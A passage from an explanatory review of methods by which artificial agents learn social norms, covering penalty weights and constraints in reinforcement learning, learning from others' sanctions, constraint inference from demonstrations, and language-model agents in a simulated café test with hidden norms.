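| Any fixed penalty weight above 1 | 1 | 0 |

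The penalty makes the agent either ignore the norm completely or give up on its task, and no weight produces the compromise the designer wanted. If the norm allows no violations, however, any weight above 1 gives the right answer. The example is therefore evidence against fixed penalties mainly for norms that tolerate some violations.

Ramirez and colleagues recommend adjusting the weight during training. In the method they use as an illustration, the weight rises whenever violations exceed the limit and falls when they are below it:

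new weight = old weight + step size × (v − ε), but never less than 0

With a constrained method, the designer sets the acceptable level of violation, and training finds the penalty weight that achieves it. In one example unrelated to norms, this took one full training run, whereas finding a suitable fixed weight took seven. A stated limit is also easier to check, because raising it visibly relaxes the requirement, while lowering a penalty weight looks like a technical adjustment.

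This method does not keep the agent from violating the norm while it learns, because the weight starts to rise only after violations have occurred. It can also become unstable, according to *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), because the weight can grow very large if the agent takes a long time to discover how to comply, and its policy then changes too abruptly. To prevent this, the paper rescales the weights on the task and the constraints so that they always add up to one.

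Ramirez and colleagues also warn that an agent that stays within its limit in training may exceed it on new data. If trinkets became twice as valuable after training ended, nothing would raise the weight again.

*Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) includes a test in which an agent explores a grid as widely as it can while keeping its behaviour within a set distance of a reference policy. A designer could perhaps use such a limit to keep a household robot close to a policy that people already find acceptable.

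Ramirez and colleagues do not object to penalties for soft preferences, and many social norms resemble soft preferences. A robot should keep quiet while a baby sleeps, but not if the kitchen is on fire. A penalty gives the right result here even if nobody anticipated a fire, whereas a strict constraint needs the exception to be specified in advance. Penalties suit norms that should give way to a large enough benefit, while constraints suit norms like the one against theft, where the benefit to the thief should not count.

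### Learning from other agents' punishments

In all of these examples, the agent learns from its own penalties, whereas people also learn from seeing others punished. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* notes that this kind of learning is hard to explain with standard reinforcement learning. An agent that could learn from other agents' punishments would need to commit fewer violations itself to learn the norms.

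*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that can "zap" others nearby. The first zap freezes the target for 25 steps. A second one soon afterwards deducts 10 points from the target and removes it for another 25 steps. Every agent receives a record of each occasion when one agent could have zapped another, including the image the potential punisher saw and whether it zapped.

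Each agent uses these records to train a classifier, a neural network that predicts whether the group would punish what is happening in an image. When the agent zaps someone, it receives a bonus if its classifier predicted punishment and a penalty twice as large if it didn't. This teaches the agent to punish what it predicts the group would punish. It learns to comply in the usual way, because being zapped lowers its reward. The classifiers are applied only to the actions of others, unlike the rules of Tan and colleagues' robot, which covered only its own actions.

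The researchers used two games in which agents do better if they agree on what to do. In the first, 16 agents share a field with 384 places for red, green or blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it occupies, so a field of one colour produces three times as many berries as an even split. But half the agents get double points for red berries and half for green, and all of them have an incentive to eat rather than plant. In the second game, agents must agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up so that apples will grow.

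With the classifiers, groups were more likely to settle on one colour or one kind of pollution, and they earned more in total, even after subtracting what they lost to punishment. The most common colour filled more than half the field on average. Agents with classifiers punished at least as much as those without, and more in the cleaning game, so the benefit must have come from whom they punished.

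The norms that emerged were not always good. Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred to red or green, because chance patterns in early planting and punishment reinforced themselves. Useless norms also emerged in the orchard, but enforcement kept the blue-berry norm in place.

The agents needed a great deal of experience to learn this. The researchers ran the berry game for up to about 500 million steps, which would take about 16 years at one step per second, though most of the learning happened in the first 100 million. The orchard newcomer needed only 300 steps, but the comparison is not entirely fair because the newcomer already knew how to plan and was learning existing norms. The agents in the berry game had to learn to see, move, plant and punish from scratch while the norms were still forming.

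Vinitsky and colleagues also varied parts of the design to find out which mattered, using 10 runs of the cleaning game for each change. Agents that learned only from punishments they had seen directly did better than agents without a classifier but worse than agents with public records. When the classifiers kept learning throughout, the group's earnings rose sharply and then collapsed. This may be because, once punishment has suppressed a behaviour, the classifier receives no more examples of it and stops classifying it as forbidden. The researchers avoided this by freezing the classifiers after 50 to 100 million steps. But a frozen classifier cannot adapt when norms change, as it would need to in a robot that moved between households.

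The environment also makes the classifier's task much easier. The classifier judges a single image, which is enough only because agents change colour to show what they last planted or cleaned, and turn grey when they have been eating without working. People in a real household don't change colour, so a robot there would have to remember who cooked to tell who ought to wash up.

### Practice in punishing

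Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, studied instead how agents learn to enforce and obey norms whose content the designers have fixed. Populations of 12 agents learned to collect berries worth 4 points each, with eight playing at a time. One kind of berry was poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent ate one, the berries it ate from then on were worth only 1 point each.

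In the first condition, no berry was taboo. In the second, the poisonous berry was taboo, and eating it marked an agent in a colour that only the others could see. In the third, a harmless berry was taboo as well, which the researchers call a "silly rule". An agent lost 35 points when another agent punished it. The punisher gained 15 points if its target was marked and lost 20 if it wasn't.

With these numbers, an agent gains from punishing only if the probability that its target is marked is above 20/35, or about 57%, so it has to learn to recognise the mark. A berry is worth at most 4 points, so an agent does better to avoid a taboo berry, even a harmless one, once others punish more than 4/35, or about 11%, of violations.

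Without taboos, the agents never learned to avoid the poison, because by the time it took effect they had eaten many other berries and could not tell which was responsible. A taboo solved this by making the penalty come sooner after the act. More surprisingly, groups with the additional silly rule did better for a time than groups with only the useful one. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods of about 100 million steps and found higher total rewards with the silly rule in the fourth, fifth and sixth. The difference in the sixth was no longer significant after they corrected for ten comparisons.

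Their explanation is that punishing is the same skill whatever the norm, while complying requires learning what each norm forbids. A second taboo gives agents more violations to practise on, so they become good at punishing sooner. Reliable punishment then makes it easier for everyone to learn what to avoid. Successful punishments rose before the number of taboo berries eaten fell, which fits this explanation. The researchers also tested each agent alone in a room with only a single berry or a marked agent. Those trained with the silly rule were quicker to punish and better at avoiding the poison.

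The correlations across populations are less conclusive. Among the 15 populations with only the useful rule, those that punished more early in training tended to spend much less time poisoned later (r = −0.79). Among the 15 with the silly rule, the correlation was weaker (r = −0.39) and not statistically significant, perhaps because all of them punished a lot.

Köster and colleagues acknowledge that this does not explain why human societies have silly rules, since they supplied both the taboos and the reward for enforcing them. It also offers little evidence about a robot that enters a household where people already know how to object. In both experiments the whole group learned together from the start, so neither measured how quickly a newcomer learns an established group's norms.

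### Norms that depend on history

Arnold and colleagues raise the more basic objection that an ordinary reward function cannot express some norms. Such a function assigns a number to what happens in the current step, so it cannot reward the same step differently depending on what came before. They direct the objection mainly at methods that infer a reward function from people's behaviour, but it applies to reinforcement learning in general.

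Their example is abstract, but a robot that carries rubbish can illustrate it. A hall connects the kitchen to the utility room. One norm requires the robot to go on to the utility room when it enters the hall from the kitchen, and another requires it to go on to the kitchen when it enters from the utility room. The state records only which room the robot is in. Mathematicians have proved that in a problem of this kind, some fixed policy, which always takes the same action in the same state, earns as much reward as any other policy. But a fixed policy takes the same action in the hall whichever room the robot came from, so it breaks at least one norm. Therefore, no reward function over these states can make obeying both norms the only way to earn the most reward.

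Arnold and colleagues write that any such policy will fail half the time. That is true of a robot that chooses its direction at random, but a robot that always turned towards the utility room would do worse. It would comply on its first trip and then break the second norm on every later one.

The usual reply is to add the missing history to the state. If the state includes the room that the robot has just left, the hall becomes two states, and an ordinary reward function can express both norms. The berry game also includes history in this way, since each agent's colour shows what it did recently.

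Arnold and colleagues accept this but point out that reinforcement learning does not itself determine which parts of the past to record. If the robot stored its whole history, it would never be in the same state twice, so it could not apply what it had learned.

A *reward machine* is a compromise. It has a few memory states, rules for which events move it from one state to another, and a separate reward function for each state. The rubbish robot needs two states, one for each room it might have come from. Reward machines can represent many norms about order and deadlines, such as paying before leaving a shop or cleaning the river within 20 steps. They cannot represent a norm that requires unlimited counting, such as returning exactly as many eggs as one has ever borrowed, unless someone sets a maximum count.

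Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019), in *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, also judge behaviour over time. Their system checks the robot's whole sequence of actions against stated norms, such as one that a buyer must get the goods before paying. At any moment each norm is fulfilled, violated or neither, and the system automatically turns this status into rewards.

These replies show that reward can express far more than the original example suggests. *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains* (2018), which restates the argument, says only that reward-based approaches "may be incapable" of representing such norms. But someone still has to supply the memory states or the stated rule. A robot without the right memory would receive contradictory penalties in the hall and could not tell why. Arnold and colleagues suggest learning a small machine of this kind directly from examples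 of acceptable and unacceptable sequences, though they call this a difficult problem.

### Giving reasons

Arnold and colleagues also argue that a system must be able to justify its actions. A person in a queue can explain that they want a ticket, or that this is how queues work. A reinforcement learner has only estimates of how much reward each action will bring, so when it makes a mistake, it has no reasoning that people could correct in conversation. Arnold and colleagues therefore propose storing norms explicitly in logic and letting the agent maximise reward among the actions that best satisfy the norms.

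Adding history to the state does not answer this objection. Vinitsky and colleagues' classifier could support only a very limited justification, that the group would probably punish something, and could not identify which feature of the image made the difference. Still, a robot can comply with a norm without being able to explain it, as people often do. The lack of reasons matters most when somebody disputes what the robot did or wants to change its behavior with one sentence instead of hundreds of penalties.

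### Where reward learning works better

Oldenburg and Tan point out that complying with a norm is generally harder than recognising compliance, so they see a continuing role for learning by trial and error. A robot may have learned that it must not bump into people in a crowded corridor and still need thousands of attempts to learn how to get through.

Practice also seems to matter for people. Heyes cites studies in which adults rated faces or music and then learned whether others agreed with them. Agreement activated the brain's reward system, while disagreement activated areas that process punishment. This fits her view that much norm learning relies on general-purpose processes, although agreeing about music is very different from obeying a norm.

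Reward learning also has an advantage for norms that nobody can state as a short rule. People notice when someone stands too close in a lift or interrupts at the wrong moment, but few could state the exact distance or timing. A program that searches for rules in a fixed vocabulary would be unlikely to find such a norm. A neural network can learn it from many small signs of approval and discomfort, if its input includes the relevant cues.

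The violations matter less in a simulation, where a robot can bump into people millions of times without hurting anyone. But a simulation can only penalise breaches of norms that somebody has programmed into it, and its simulated people have to react as real ones would. A robot can therefore use it to learn how to comply with a norm that the simulation's designers know about, but not to learn that Casey minds about the mug. In Tomic and colleagues' approach, norms refer to roles such as "buyer" instead of particular people or places, so the same norms can generate rewards in different environments. A robot could learn such a norm from a single statement in the house and then practise complying with it in simulation.

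## Learning constraints from demonstrations

A robot that learns from its own penalties has to break a norm before it can learn it. With demonstrations, it can instead learn from the choices of someone who already follows the norm. But a recording shows only what that person did, so the robot also has to decide what to learn from it.

### Actions, goals or limits

Suppose the robot watches somebody clear a table but leave Casey's mug behind. It could copy the actions (*behavioural cloning*). It could infer a reward function that would explain them (*inverse reinforcement learning*, so called because ordinary reinforcement learning goes from a reward function to behaviour). Or it could take the goal of clearing the table as known and look for a constraint that would explain why the person left the mug (*constraint inference*).

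| What the robot learns | What it might take from the recording | What it does at another table |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | reach for the plate, then the glass, then stop | repeats the movements from the most similar moment |
| A reward function | a cleared cup earns 1 point, but taking Casey's mug costs 1.5 | takes the mug if that ever becomes worth more than it costs |
| A constraint | a cleared cup earns 1 point, and Casey's mug is off limits | leaves the mug, however many points it would earn |

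Cloning is the simplest of these. The robot treats each moment of the recording as an example and trains a model to predict the person's action from the situation. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, warn that small errors can cascade. A robot that predicts the right action 99% of the time will get through 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. After a mistake, it may be in a situation the person was never in, where its predictions are likely to be worse. A cloned policy also transfers poorly to places where the same actions have different effects, and it copies the person's habits along with their norms.

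Liu and colleagues use an example to show how a learned penalty and a learned constraint differ. The shortest path to a goal earns 10 points, the next shortest earns 9, and the demonstrators always take the longer one. Either a constraint forbidding the shortest path or a penalty above 1 point, such as 1.5, would explain this. The two lead to different choices if the longer path earns only 8 points in a new place. A learner that inferred the 1.5-point penalty would take the shortest path, which is worth 8.5 after the penalty, while a learner that inferred the constraint would still take the longer one.

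The demonstrations show only that the penalty is more than 1 point, so a learner that settles on 1.5 is guessing. Constraints therefore transfer to new situations better than penalties do, provided that the norm is absolute. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Hugessen and others, which explored whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could replace constraint inference. The ordinary method makes training more stable, but its results are harder to generalise.

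### Why many reward functions fit the same conduct

A more basic problem with inverse reinforcement learning is that demonstrations never determine a unique reward function. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the extreme case of a reward function that is zero everywhere, which fits any demonstration because every behaviour is optimal under it.

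A less trivial example is to add 5 points whenever the robot enters the kitchen and subtract 5 whenever it leaves. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, this changes the total for every route between the same two rooms by the same amount. The best route stays the same, so we can't tell from recordings of such trips whether the extra points are there.

A common way to choose among reward functions is *maximum-entropy* inverse reinforcement learning, which *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes as background to its own method. As in the orchard newcomer's model of other agents, the probability of a sequence of actions grows exponentially with its total reward. The program adjusts the reward until the predicted behaviour matches the demonstrations in its average features, such as the number of cups cleared and steps walked. This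 gives the robot a usable reward function, but rewards like the kitchen points remain undetectable.

Other people add another ambiguity. If a cook hands a colleague a knife, the cook may like passing things or may want the colleague to do well. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, separate these motives by watching the same agents in different groups. They model the total reward R of agent i as

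R = own reward + λ × average of the other agents' own rewards,

where λ is the agent's level of altruism. A selfish agent has a λ of 0, and an agent that wants others to do badly has a negative one. In a single group, the observer can often explain the same behaviour with a different λ and different rewards. An explanation that fits one group may fail in another, because the agent's colleagues there want different things. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that if every agent appears in two groups, and the groups behave differently enough, the observer can identify λ exactly and each agent's own reward up to a constant.

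They tested this on simulated agents in randomly generated three-player games. With 200 recordings from a single group, their best method's error in estimating altruism was 0.352, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. With the same number of recordings spread over four groups, the error fell to 0.024. Another of their methods improved only from 0.059 to 0.040, so how much the additional groups help depends on the method.

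In a second test, three simulated chefs, all selfish or slightly antisocial, worked in pairs. The program had to learn what they wanted and then produce a partner with any chosen level of altruism. The researchers measured how far the other chef's results differed from what a partner that knew the true rewards would have achieved. The error was 0.025 with recordings from three pairs, 0.330 with recordings from one pair, and 0.548 for behavioural cloning, which could only repeat the unhelpful behaviour it had seen. When the researchers used a rival reward-learning method and set its partner to be more altruistic, the other chef did no better and sometimes did worse.

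An observer could separate norms from tastes in a similar way, although altruism is not itself a norm. If a colleague leaves the office biscuits alone but eats biscuits everywhere else, dislike is a poor explanation. Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that agents know what the others want and are equally altruistic towards everyone. A model of a norm that applies only at work would instead have to keep tastes fixed and let the rules vary with the group.

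### How a constraint makes a demonstration more probable

Constraint inference avoids much of this ambiguity by assuming that the observer already knows the reward. Scobee and Sastry start from the maximum-entropy model. If R is the total reward of a route, then

P(route) = exp(R) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible routes and makes the probabilities add up to one. A constraint removes every route that breaks it. This reduces Z but leaves exp(R) unchanged for the remaining routes, so each of them becomes more probable.

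If a constraint rules out routes with a total probability of q, each remaining route becomes 1/(1 − q) times as probable, because the remaining probabilities must sum to 1. N independent demonstrations that all comply together become (1/(1 − q))ᴺ times as probable. For example, if q is 0.6, one compliant demonstration becomes 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as probable, and three together become 2.5³, or about 15.6, times as probable. A demonstration that breaks the constraint has a probability of zero.

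Suppose people can walk from the kitchen to the garden through the study, along the hall or round by the porch. The study is the shortest route. Under the robot's reward function, exp(R) is 6 for the study, 3 for the hall and 1 for the porch, so the robot predicts that people will choose these routes 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. The robot then sees three people go along the hall.

| Candidate constraint | Probability it rules out | Factor for one demonstration | Factor for three |
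|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| Stay off the porch | 10% | 1.11 | 1.37 |
| Stay out of the study | 60% | 2.5 | 15.6 |
| Stay out of both | 70% | 3.33 | 37 |
| Stay out of the hall | 30% | 0 | 0 |

This resembles the size principle, but it depends on how tempting the excluded options were as well as how many there were. Avoiding the study is strong evidence of a constraint because the study was the obvious route.

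The best-scoring constraint in the table forbids everything the demonstrators did not do. Scobee and Sastry call this a trivial solution and suggest, among other remedies, restricting the hypothesis space to plausible constraints or penalising large ones. Their own program starts with no constraints and adds one situation, action or feature at a time. At each step, it picks the one that rules out the most probability without contradicting any demonstration. It stops when another constraint would bring its predictions only slightly closer to the observed behaviour.

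### Unpopular or forbidden?

A robot using this method can mistake an unpopular route for a forbidden one. Suppose the study is cold, so people choose it only 10% of the time when they are free to use it. The chance that three people in a row avoid it is then 73%. The robot calculates this chance as only 6.4%, because its reward function includes distance but not temperature. It therefore multiplies the odds of a ban by 15.6, when the correct factor is 1.37.

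The mistake can happen even when the reward function is right. Suppose the study is forbidden but the porch isn't. People then choose the hall 75% of the time, so there is a 42% chance that none of three demonstrators will use the porch. In those cases, a robot that only looked for the constraints that made the demonstrations most probable would infer that the porch was forbidden too.

The program's stopping rule does not necessarily prevent this. It compares the predicted and observed shares of each route, regardless of how many demonstrations produced them. With the threshold Scobee and Sastry used in their main examples, the program would forbid both the study and the porch after a single person had walked along the hall. A Bayesian learner with a prior against bans would need more evidence, but Scobee and Sastry assume that all sets of constraints are equally probable beforehand.

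Their experiments show the same weakness. A simulated agent crossed a nine-by-nine grid, preferring short routes, under hidden constraints on where it could go and how it could move. With 100 demonstrations, the program found most of these constraints. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, its predictions matched the demonstrations closely, but many of the constraints it inferred were false.

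The program also missed a real constraint, a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal lay to the right of the start, so hardly anyone would have made that move even if it were allowed. Likewise, if nobody has a reason to open Casey's diary, people who leave it shut provide almost no evidence of a norm against opening it.

Scobee and Sastry recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They first estimated the reward function from people crossing the same space without the obstacle, which reduces the risk of mistaking ordinary preferences for constraints. The program correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but it also marked three free squares. A household robot could use a similar baseline if it had watched people before a norm took effect, but it will usually arrive after the norm is in place.

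The method treats norms and physical obstacles alike. In Scobee and Sastry's example, a driver has a speed limit of 100 km/h and an engine that cannot accelerate the car faster than 4 m/s². Both limits keep certain actions out of the recordings. A robot with a stronger engine should obey the speed limit and ignore the acceleration limit, but the recordings don't show which limit is the norm.

The method also needs every demonstration to comply fully. If one person takes a shortcut through the study, the method cannot infer the ban, however many others avoid the room. Scobee and Sastry suggest relaxing this requirement in later work. Cranefield and colleagues' observer already allowed for violations by assuming that agents ignore a norm some of the time.

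### From a list of squares to a neural network

A program can check every square of a small grid, but not every possible position of a robot with many joints. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020) therefore train a neural network to estimate whether an action is allowed in a given situation. Researchers now use the paper's title as the name for this kind of method.

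The learner is given the reward and alternates between two steps. First, it trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible within the constraints found so far. Then it compares where that policy goes with where the demonstrators went, and adjusts the network to forbid what only the policy does. For example, if the policy takes a shortcut that the demonstrators avoided, the learner adjusts the network to forbid it and has to find another route. The training also penalises the network for forbidding too much.

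In the simplest test, an agent earned 3 points each time it drove onto a gold square on a rectangular track. The designers wanted it to drive round the track, but it could earn more by going back and forth over one square. The program learned the missing constraint from a single demonstration of 200 steps. It needed 10 demonstrations for a simulated two-legged runner and 45 for a four-legged robot, whose hidden constraint was not to go more than a short distance backwards. In all three tests, the program performed as well as the demonstrators.

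These numbers do not show that one demonstration is enough to learn a norm in general, because the learner already knew the reward and practised for a long time in a simulator to find out what the demonstrators were avoiding. The simulator let it go anywhere, so it could break the constraint without harm. In a real kitchen, the same practice would involve actually breaking the norm, for example by reaching for Casey's mug.

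Anwar and colleagues also tested whether the constraint learned from the four-legged robot carried over to two others, a simple robot rewarded for moving in a circle and a four-legged one with two disabled legs. Only agents that used the new method's constraint performed as well as a demonstrator. Two alternative methods produced agents that committed no violations but collected less reward than an agent that ignored the constraint. The constraints these methods learned apparently forbade so much that the robots could hardly do their tasks. One of the alternatives had matched the new method on the original robots, so its overgeneralisation showed only after the transfer.

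Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. Liu and colleagues' 2024 survey lists 18 methods, most of which can handle actions with uncertain outcomes. Only six are for demonstrations that cover only part of the environment, as is normal when a learner has few examples. Four are for several agents, which matters for social norms because different people's behaviour can be evidence for a shared rule. The survey also describes a 2024 method by Peng and Billard for cases where the policy and the demonstrators visit many of the same places. It first picks out the actions most reliably off limits and trains the network on those, instead of forbidding everything the policy does.

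In *Symplex*, Deane and Ray (2025) raise two objections to current methods, both relevant to norms. People cannot easily check a constraint spread over thousands of combinations of situation and action. Such a constraint also applies only to the environment where the program learned it, so a ban on certain squares of one map is useless on another. A rule such as "stay on the road" would avoid both problems.

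### Evidence in an undisturbed room

An observer can sometimes infer a constraint without a demonstration. If a vase is intact in a room where people could easily have knocked it over, they have probably been avoiding it. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) uses this idea to infer people's preferences from one observed state of a room.

Their program considers many possible reward functions for Alice, who was in the room before the robot. For each one, it works out how Alice might have acted and how likely those actions were to leave the room as it is now. Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times, and half of the equally good routes run over a vase. The vase would have survived with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000, if she didn't care about it, and would certainly be intact if she always avoided it. A single observation of the intact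 vase therefore favours the second explanation by about 1,000 to 1.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a similar example, in which a robot can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet shows no signs of being walked on, the robot can infer that people have deliberately avoided it.

Shah and colleagues compared their program with three other approaches in small simulated rooms. In most tests, the robot's instructions left out something that Alice cared about. The table shows whether the robot behaved as she would have wanted.

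| Test | Follow instructions only | Avoid any change | Avoid closing off options | Infer Alice's preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk round a vase | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Don't step on a moving toy train | no | no | yes | yes |
| Pick apples, as Alice had been doing | no | no | no | yes |
| Put a new battery in the train | no | no | no | yes |
| Walk round a vase far from Alice's route | no | yes | yes | no |

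The robot that avoided any change broke the train to stop it from moving. The robot that inferred Alice's preferences did better because it could distinguish changes she wanted from changes she didn't. In the battery test, it noticed that one battery was gone and the train was still running, so it inferred that she wanted the train to run. It also wrongly inferred that she disliked having batteries, but this did no harm in the test.

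The distant vase poses the same problem as the diagonal move in Scobee and Sastry's grid. Alice would never have gone near the vase, so finding it intact gave the robot no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot walked over it. This failure depended on the robot knowing where Alice had started. If the robot had thought she could have started anywhere, some of her possible routes would have crossed the vase, and finding it intact would have been evidence that she cared about it.

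To learn from one state, the robot needed a lot of other knowledge. The researchers gave it an exact model of how the room worked and a list of relevant features, such as the number of broken vases, and they acknowledge that these assumptions are unrealistic. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced the exact model and the feature list with learned models, and reproduced a particular skill in a simulated robot from a single state. Copying a skill is different from inferring a prohibition, and in either case the robot learns what someone wanted, which may not be a norm that others share.

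### A road rule with an exception

Deane and Ray's system, SYMPLEX, learns readable rules from demonstrations by combining a constraint learner with inductive logic programming. It starts with recordings of drivers and a simulated road network without traffic rules, then learns the rules over repeated cycles.

A *deep Q-learner*, which uses a neural network to estimate how much reward each action will bring, looks for the best way to reach a goal. The system picks an action that the Q-learner ranks highest but no demonstrator took, such as cutting across the grass. A second program, ACUITY, searches for a general rule that forbids this action. The system then subtracts a penalty from the reward of every action the rule forbids, and the Q-learner looks for a new best route. The system learned that an action is invalid if it takes the car off the road, or into a junction when the light is red.

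Deane and Ray then added new recordings from a larger map, where a pothole blocks part of the road. With an absolute ban on leaving the road, the car could not get past. SYMPLEX instead penalises violations, with larger penalties for newly learned rules. From the new recordings it learned, without having to start again, not to drive into the pothole. Leaving the road then carried the smaller penalty, so the car drove round the hole and returned to the road.

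This is a useful way to handle a defeasible norm, but it depends on the order of learning. If the car had learned about the pothole first and about staying on the road second, leaving the road would have carried the larger penalty, and the car might have driven into the hole. The system also doesn't necessarily store the exception as a rule. It may leave the road because the gain outweighs the penalty, in which case it would also leave the road for any other large enough gain.

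A person can correct the rules as they form. For example, someone who sees "stay on the road" can reject it and direct ACUITY towards rules that mention potholes, or give it an informative example. Deane and Ray expect this to speed up learning. Their three-page extended abstract shows in one case study that the combination can work, but it does not report how many demonstrations the system needed, how many violations it committed or how it compares with other methods.

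### A shop where everything unseen is forbidden

Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately adopt nearly the solution that Scobee and Sastry try to avoid. If their learner sees only one action in a situation, it treats that action as required; if it sees several, it treats them all as permitted. It treats all other actions as forbidden unless told otherwise. It then uses reinforcement learning to choose among the permitted actions.

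The method was tested in a simulated supermarket, where the norms include not bumping into other shoppers, not stealing carts and not leaving without paying. The first task was to walk from anywhere in the shop to the baskets. Of the shop's 437 squares, 88 are inaccessible or already at the goal. After 1,000 demonstrations, the learner had a single required action for 278 of the remaining 349 squares, or 80%. It therefore had little left to learn and reached the baskets nearly every time from the start of its own training.

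An ordinary reinforcement learner penalized for violations needed about 1,500 attempts to do well. On the full shopping task, it could commit more than 50 violations in a single early attempt. Scheutz and Little also ran maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on the basket task. It recovered roughly the right reward function, with a large reward for reaching the baskets and a small penalty for each step, but it took about 50 hours.

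This is a rare direct comparison between a learner that extracts explicit norms and reward-based methods, but the learners started with different information. The norm learner had 1,000 demonstrations, while the ordinary reinforcement learner had none. The demonstrations came from another reinforcement learner, which had trained for 2,500 attempts with penalties for violations, so producing them still required trial and error. People could have given the demonstrations instead, which would have avoided this, but 1,000 demonstrations would be a lot of work for them.

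The 50 hours may also reflect the particular algorithm more than inverse reinforcement learning in general. In *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints*, Kalweit, Werling and colleagues (2020) report speed-ups of up to several orders of magnitude over maximum-entropy methods on a standard test. A hundredfold speed-up would reduce 50 hours to half an hour. They also trained a simulated car to change lanes competently from the equivalent of 30 minutes of demonstrations.

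The most important missing comparison is with behavioural cloning, which Scheutz and Little leave to future work. On four fifths of the squares, their learner repeats the action it saw, as a cloned policy would. Cloning might therefore have been just as fast, and without that comparison we cannot tell how much the labels "required" and "forbidden" contributed.

Scheutz and Little report that their learner never broke a norm during or after training. This follows from the design as long as the demonstrators comply and each action always has the same effect. But in the basket task, the learner's state contains only its own position, so if it saw someone walk down an empty aisle, it would treat the same step as required when another shopper was standing in the way.

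If actions could fail, the learner might also land on a square that no demonstrator had visited, where it would treat every action as forbidden. Scheutz and Little suggest that more general norms or background knowledge could help it decide what to do there. They also acknowledge that its low-level norms would not transfer to a shop with a different layout.

Scheutz and Little recognise that the labels often misdescribe norms. An action may be the only one observed because it is the best way to the baskets. Even if two actions are equally good, three demonstrators who choose at random will all pick the same one a quarter of the time, and the learner will label it required. If people choose a permitted alternative only 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance that none of 20 demonstrators will use it. Further demonstrations can correct such errors, because the learner stops treating an action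 as required once it observes an alternative. Until then, the learner avoids some permitted actions, which is safer in a shop than taking forbidden ones.

A second algorithm learns more general norms from far fewer examples. Scheutz and Little gave it two complete shopping trips with different shopping lists. It found the places that both shoppers had visited and compared the facts before and after each visit, such as whether the shopper had a basket. From these changes it inferred that a shopper must at some point get a basket, put something in it, pay and leave.

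These rules could apply in any supermarket, and a robot could use them to explain its behaviour, for example by saying it had to pay before leaving. But only paying is clearly a norm. Putting food in the basket is part of shopping, and a customer who leaves with nothing has done nothing wrong. The algorithm infers rules from what the trips have in common, so if both lists had included milk, it might have inferred that everyone must buy milk. Observing a third shopper who didn't buy any would correct this mistake. No number of compliant shoppers would show that paying is a norm and taking a basket is only a convenience, because they all do both. The learner would need to see how people react when somebody leaves without paying.

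## Language-model agents that must work out an unfamiliar norm

Scheutz and Little's learner had little information about shops beyond the trips it had observed. A large language model has been trained on many descriptions of paying, queueing and borrowing, so an agent built on one might need much less evidence to learn how a particular shop or household does things. It can also take that evidence as ordinary text, without a designer turning it into conditions, candidate norms or rewards.

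A language-model agent learns an unfamiliar norm from what it has just read, which researchers call *in-context learning*. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed while people use it, but its output also depends on its *context*, all the text it can currently read. Suppose the context lists four objects, with "leave it" after Casey's mug, "take it" after Blake's mug, "leave it" after Casey's plate and nothing after Casey's fork. The model will probably write "leave it" for the fork. Once an observation drops out of the context, it can't affect the model's behaviour unless the model or the program around it has kept a note.

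### Why familiar norms make a poor test

Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, gave five models short stories about knocking on doors, littering, queueing, being punctual and offering a seat to an elderly person. Each story had six versions, which differed in whether someone complied and how bystanders reacted. The models answered eight questions about each version, such as what the norm was and whether anyone had scolded the violator. The two best models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL, got more than 96% of the answers right. The models did worse on comic strips of the same stories.

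These results show that the models know the norms, but not that they could learn them. In one version, somebody breaks the norm and nobody reacts. A reader who had never heard of queueing would see only one person stepping in front of another, so a model that names the norm must have known it already. The study tested whether models can recognise and reason about norms, so its results don't show how an agent would cope with a household rule that appears nowhere in its training text.

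Researchers who want to test learning make up arbitrary norms, like the taboo on harmless berries in Köster and colleagues' experiment, because a model can't recall a rule that somebody has just invented. It can still have expectations about what kinds of rules exist, and rules about closed doors are more common than rules about zigzag queues.

### Fifty hidden norms

NormGym, the test environment by Li and colleagues, places a newcomer in a simulated café with a hidden norm. The café is a grid with six to ten agents, including the newcomer. Their orange, green or blue shirts mark three social groups. On each turn, an agent moves one square or waits. The newcomer has its own task, such as taking a seat and then leaving. NormGym includes 50 norms in four families.

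| Family | Number of norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Everyone must leave by the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | Nobody may move on three turns in a row |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue must zigzag away from the counter |
| Allocation | 11 | People must fill the seats from left to right |

Agents are able to break the norm, but a red X marks the violator for one step. The newcomer also loses 20 points for each violation, while it earns only 10 for each completed goal. One of the other agents always ignores the norm, so the newcomer has violations to observe.

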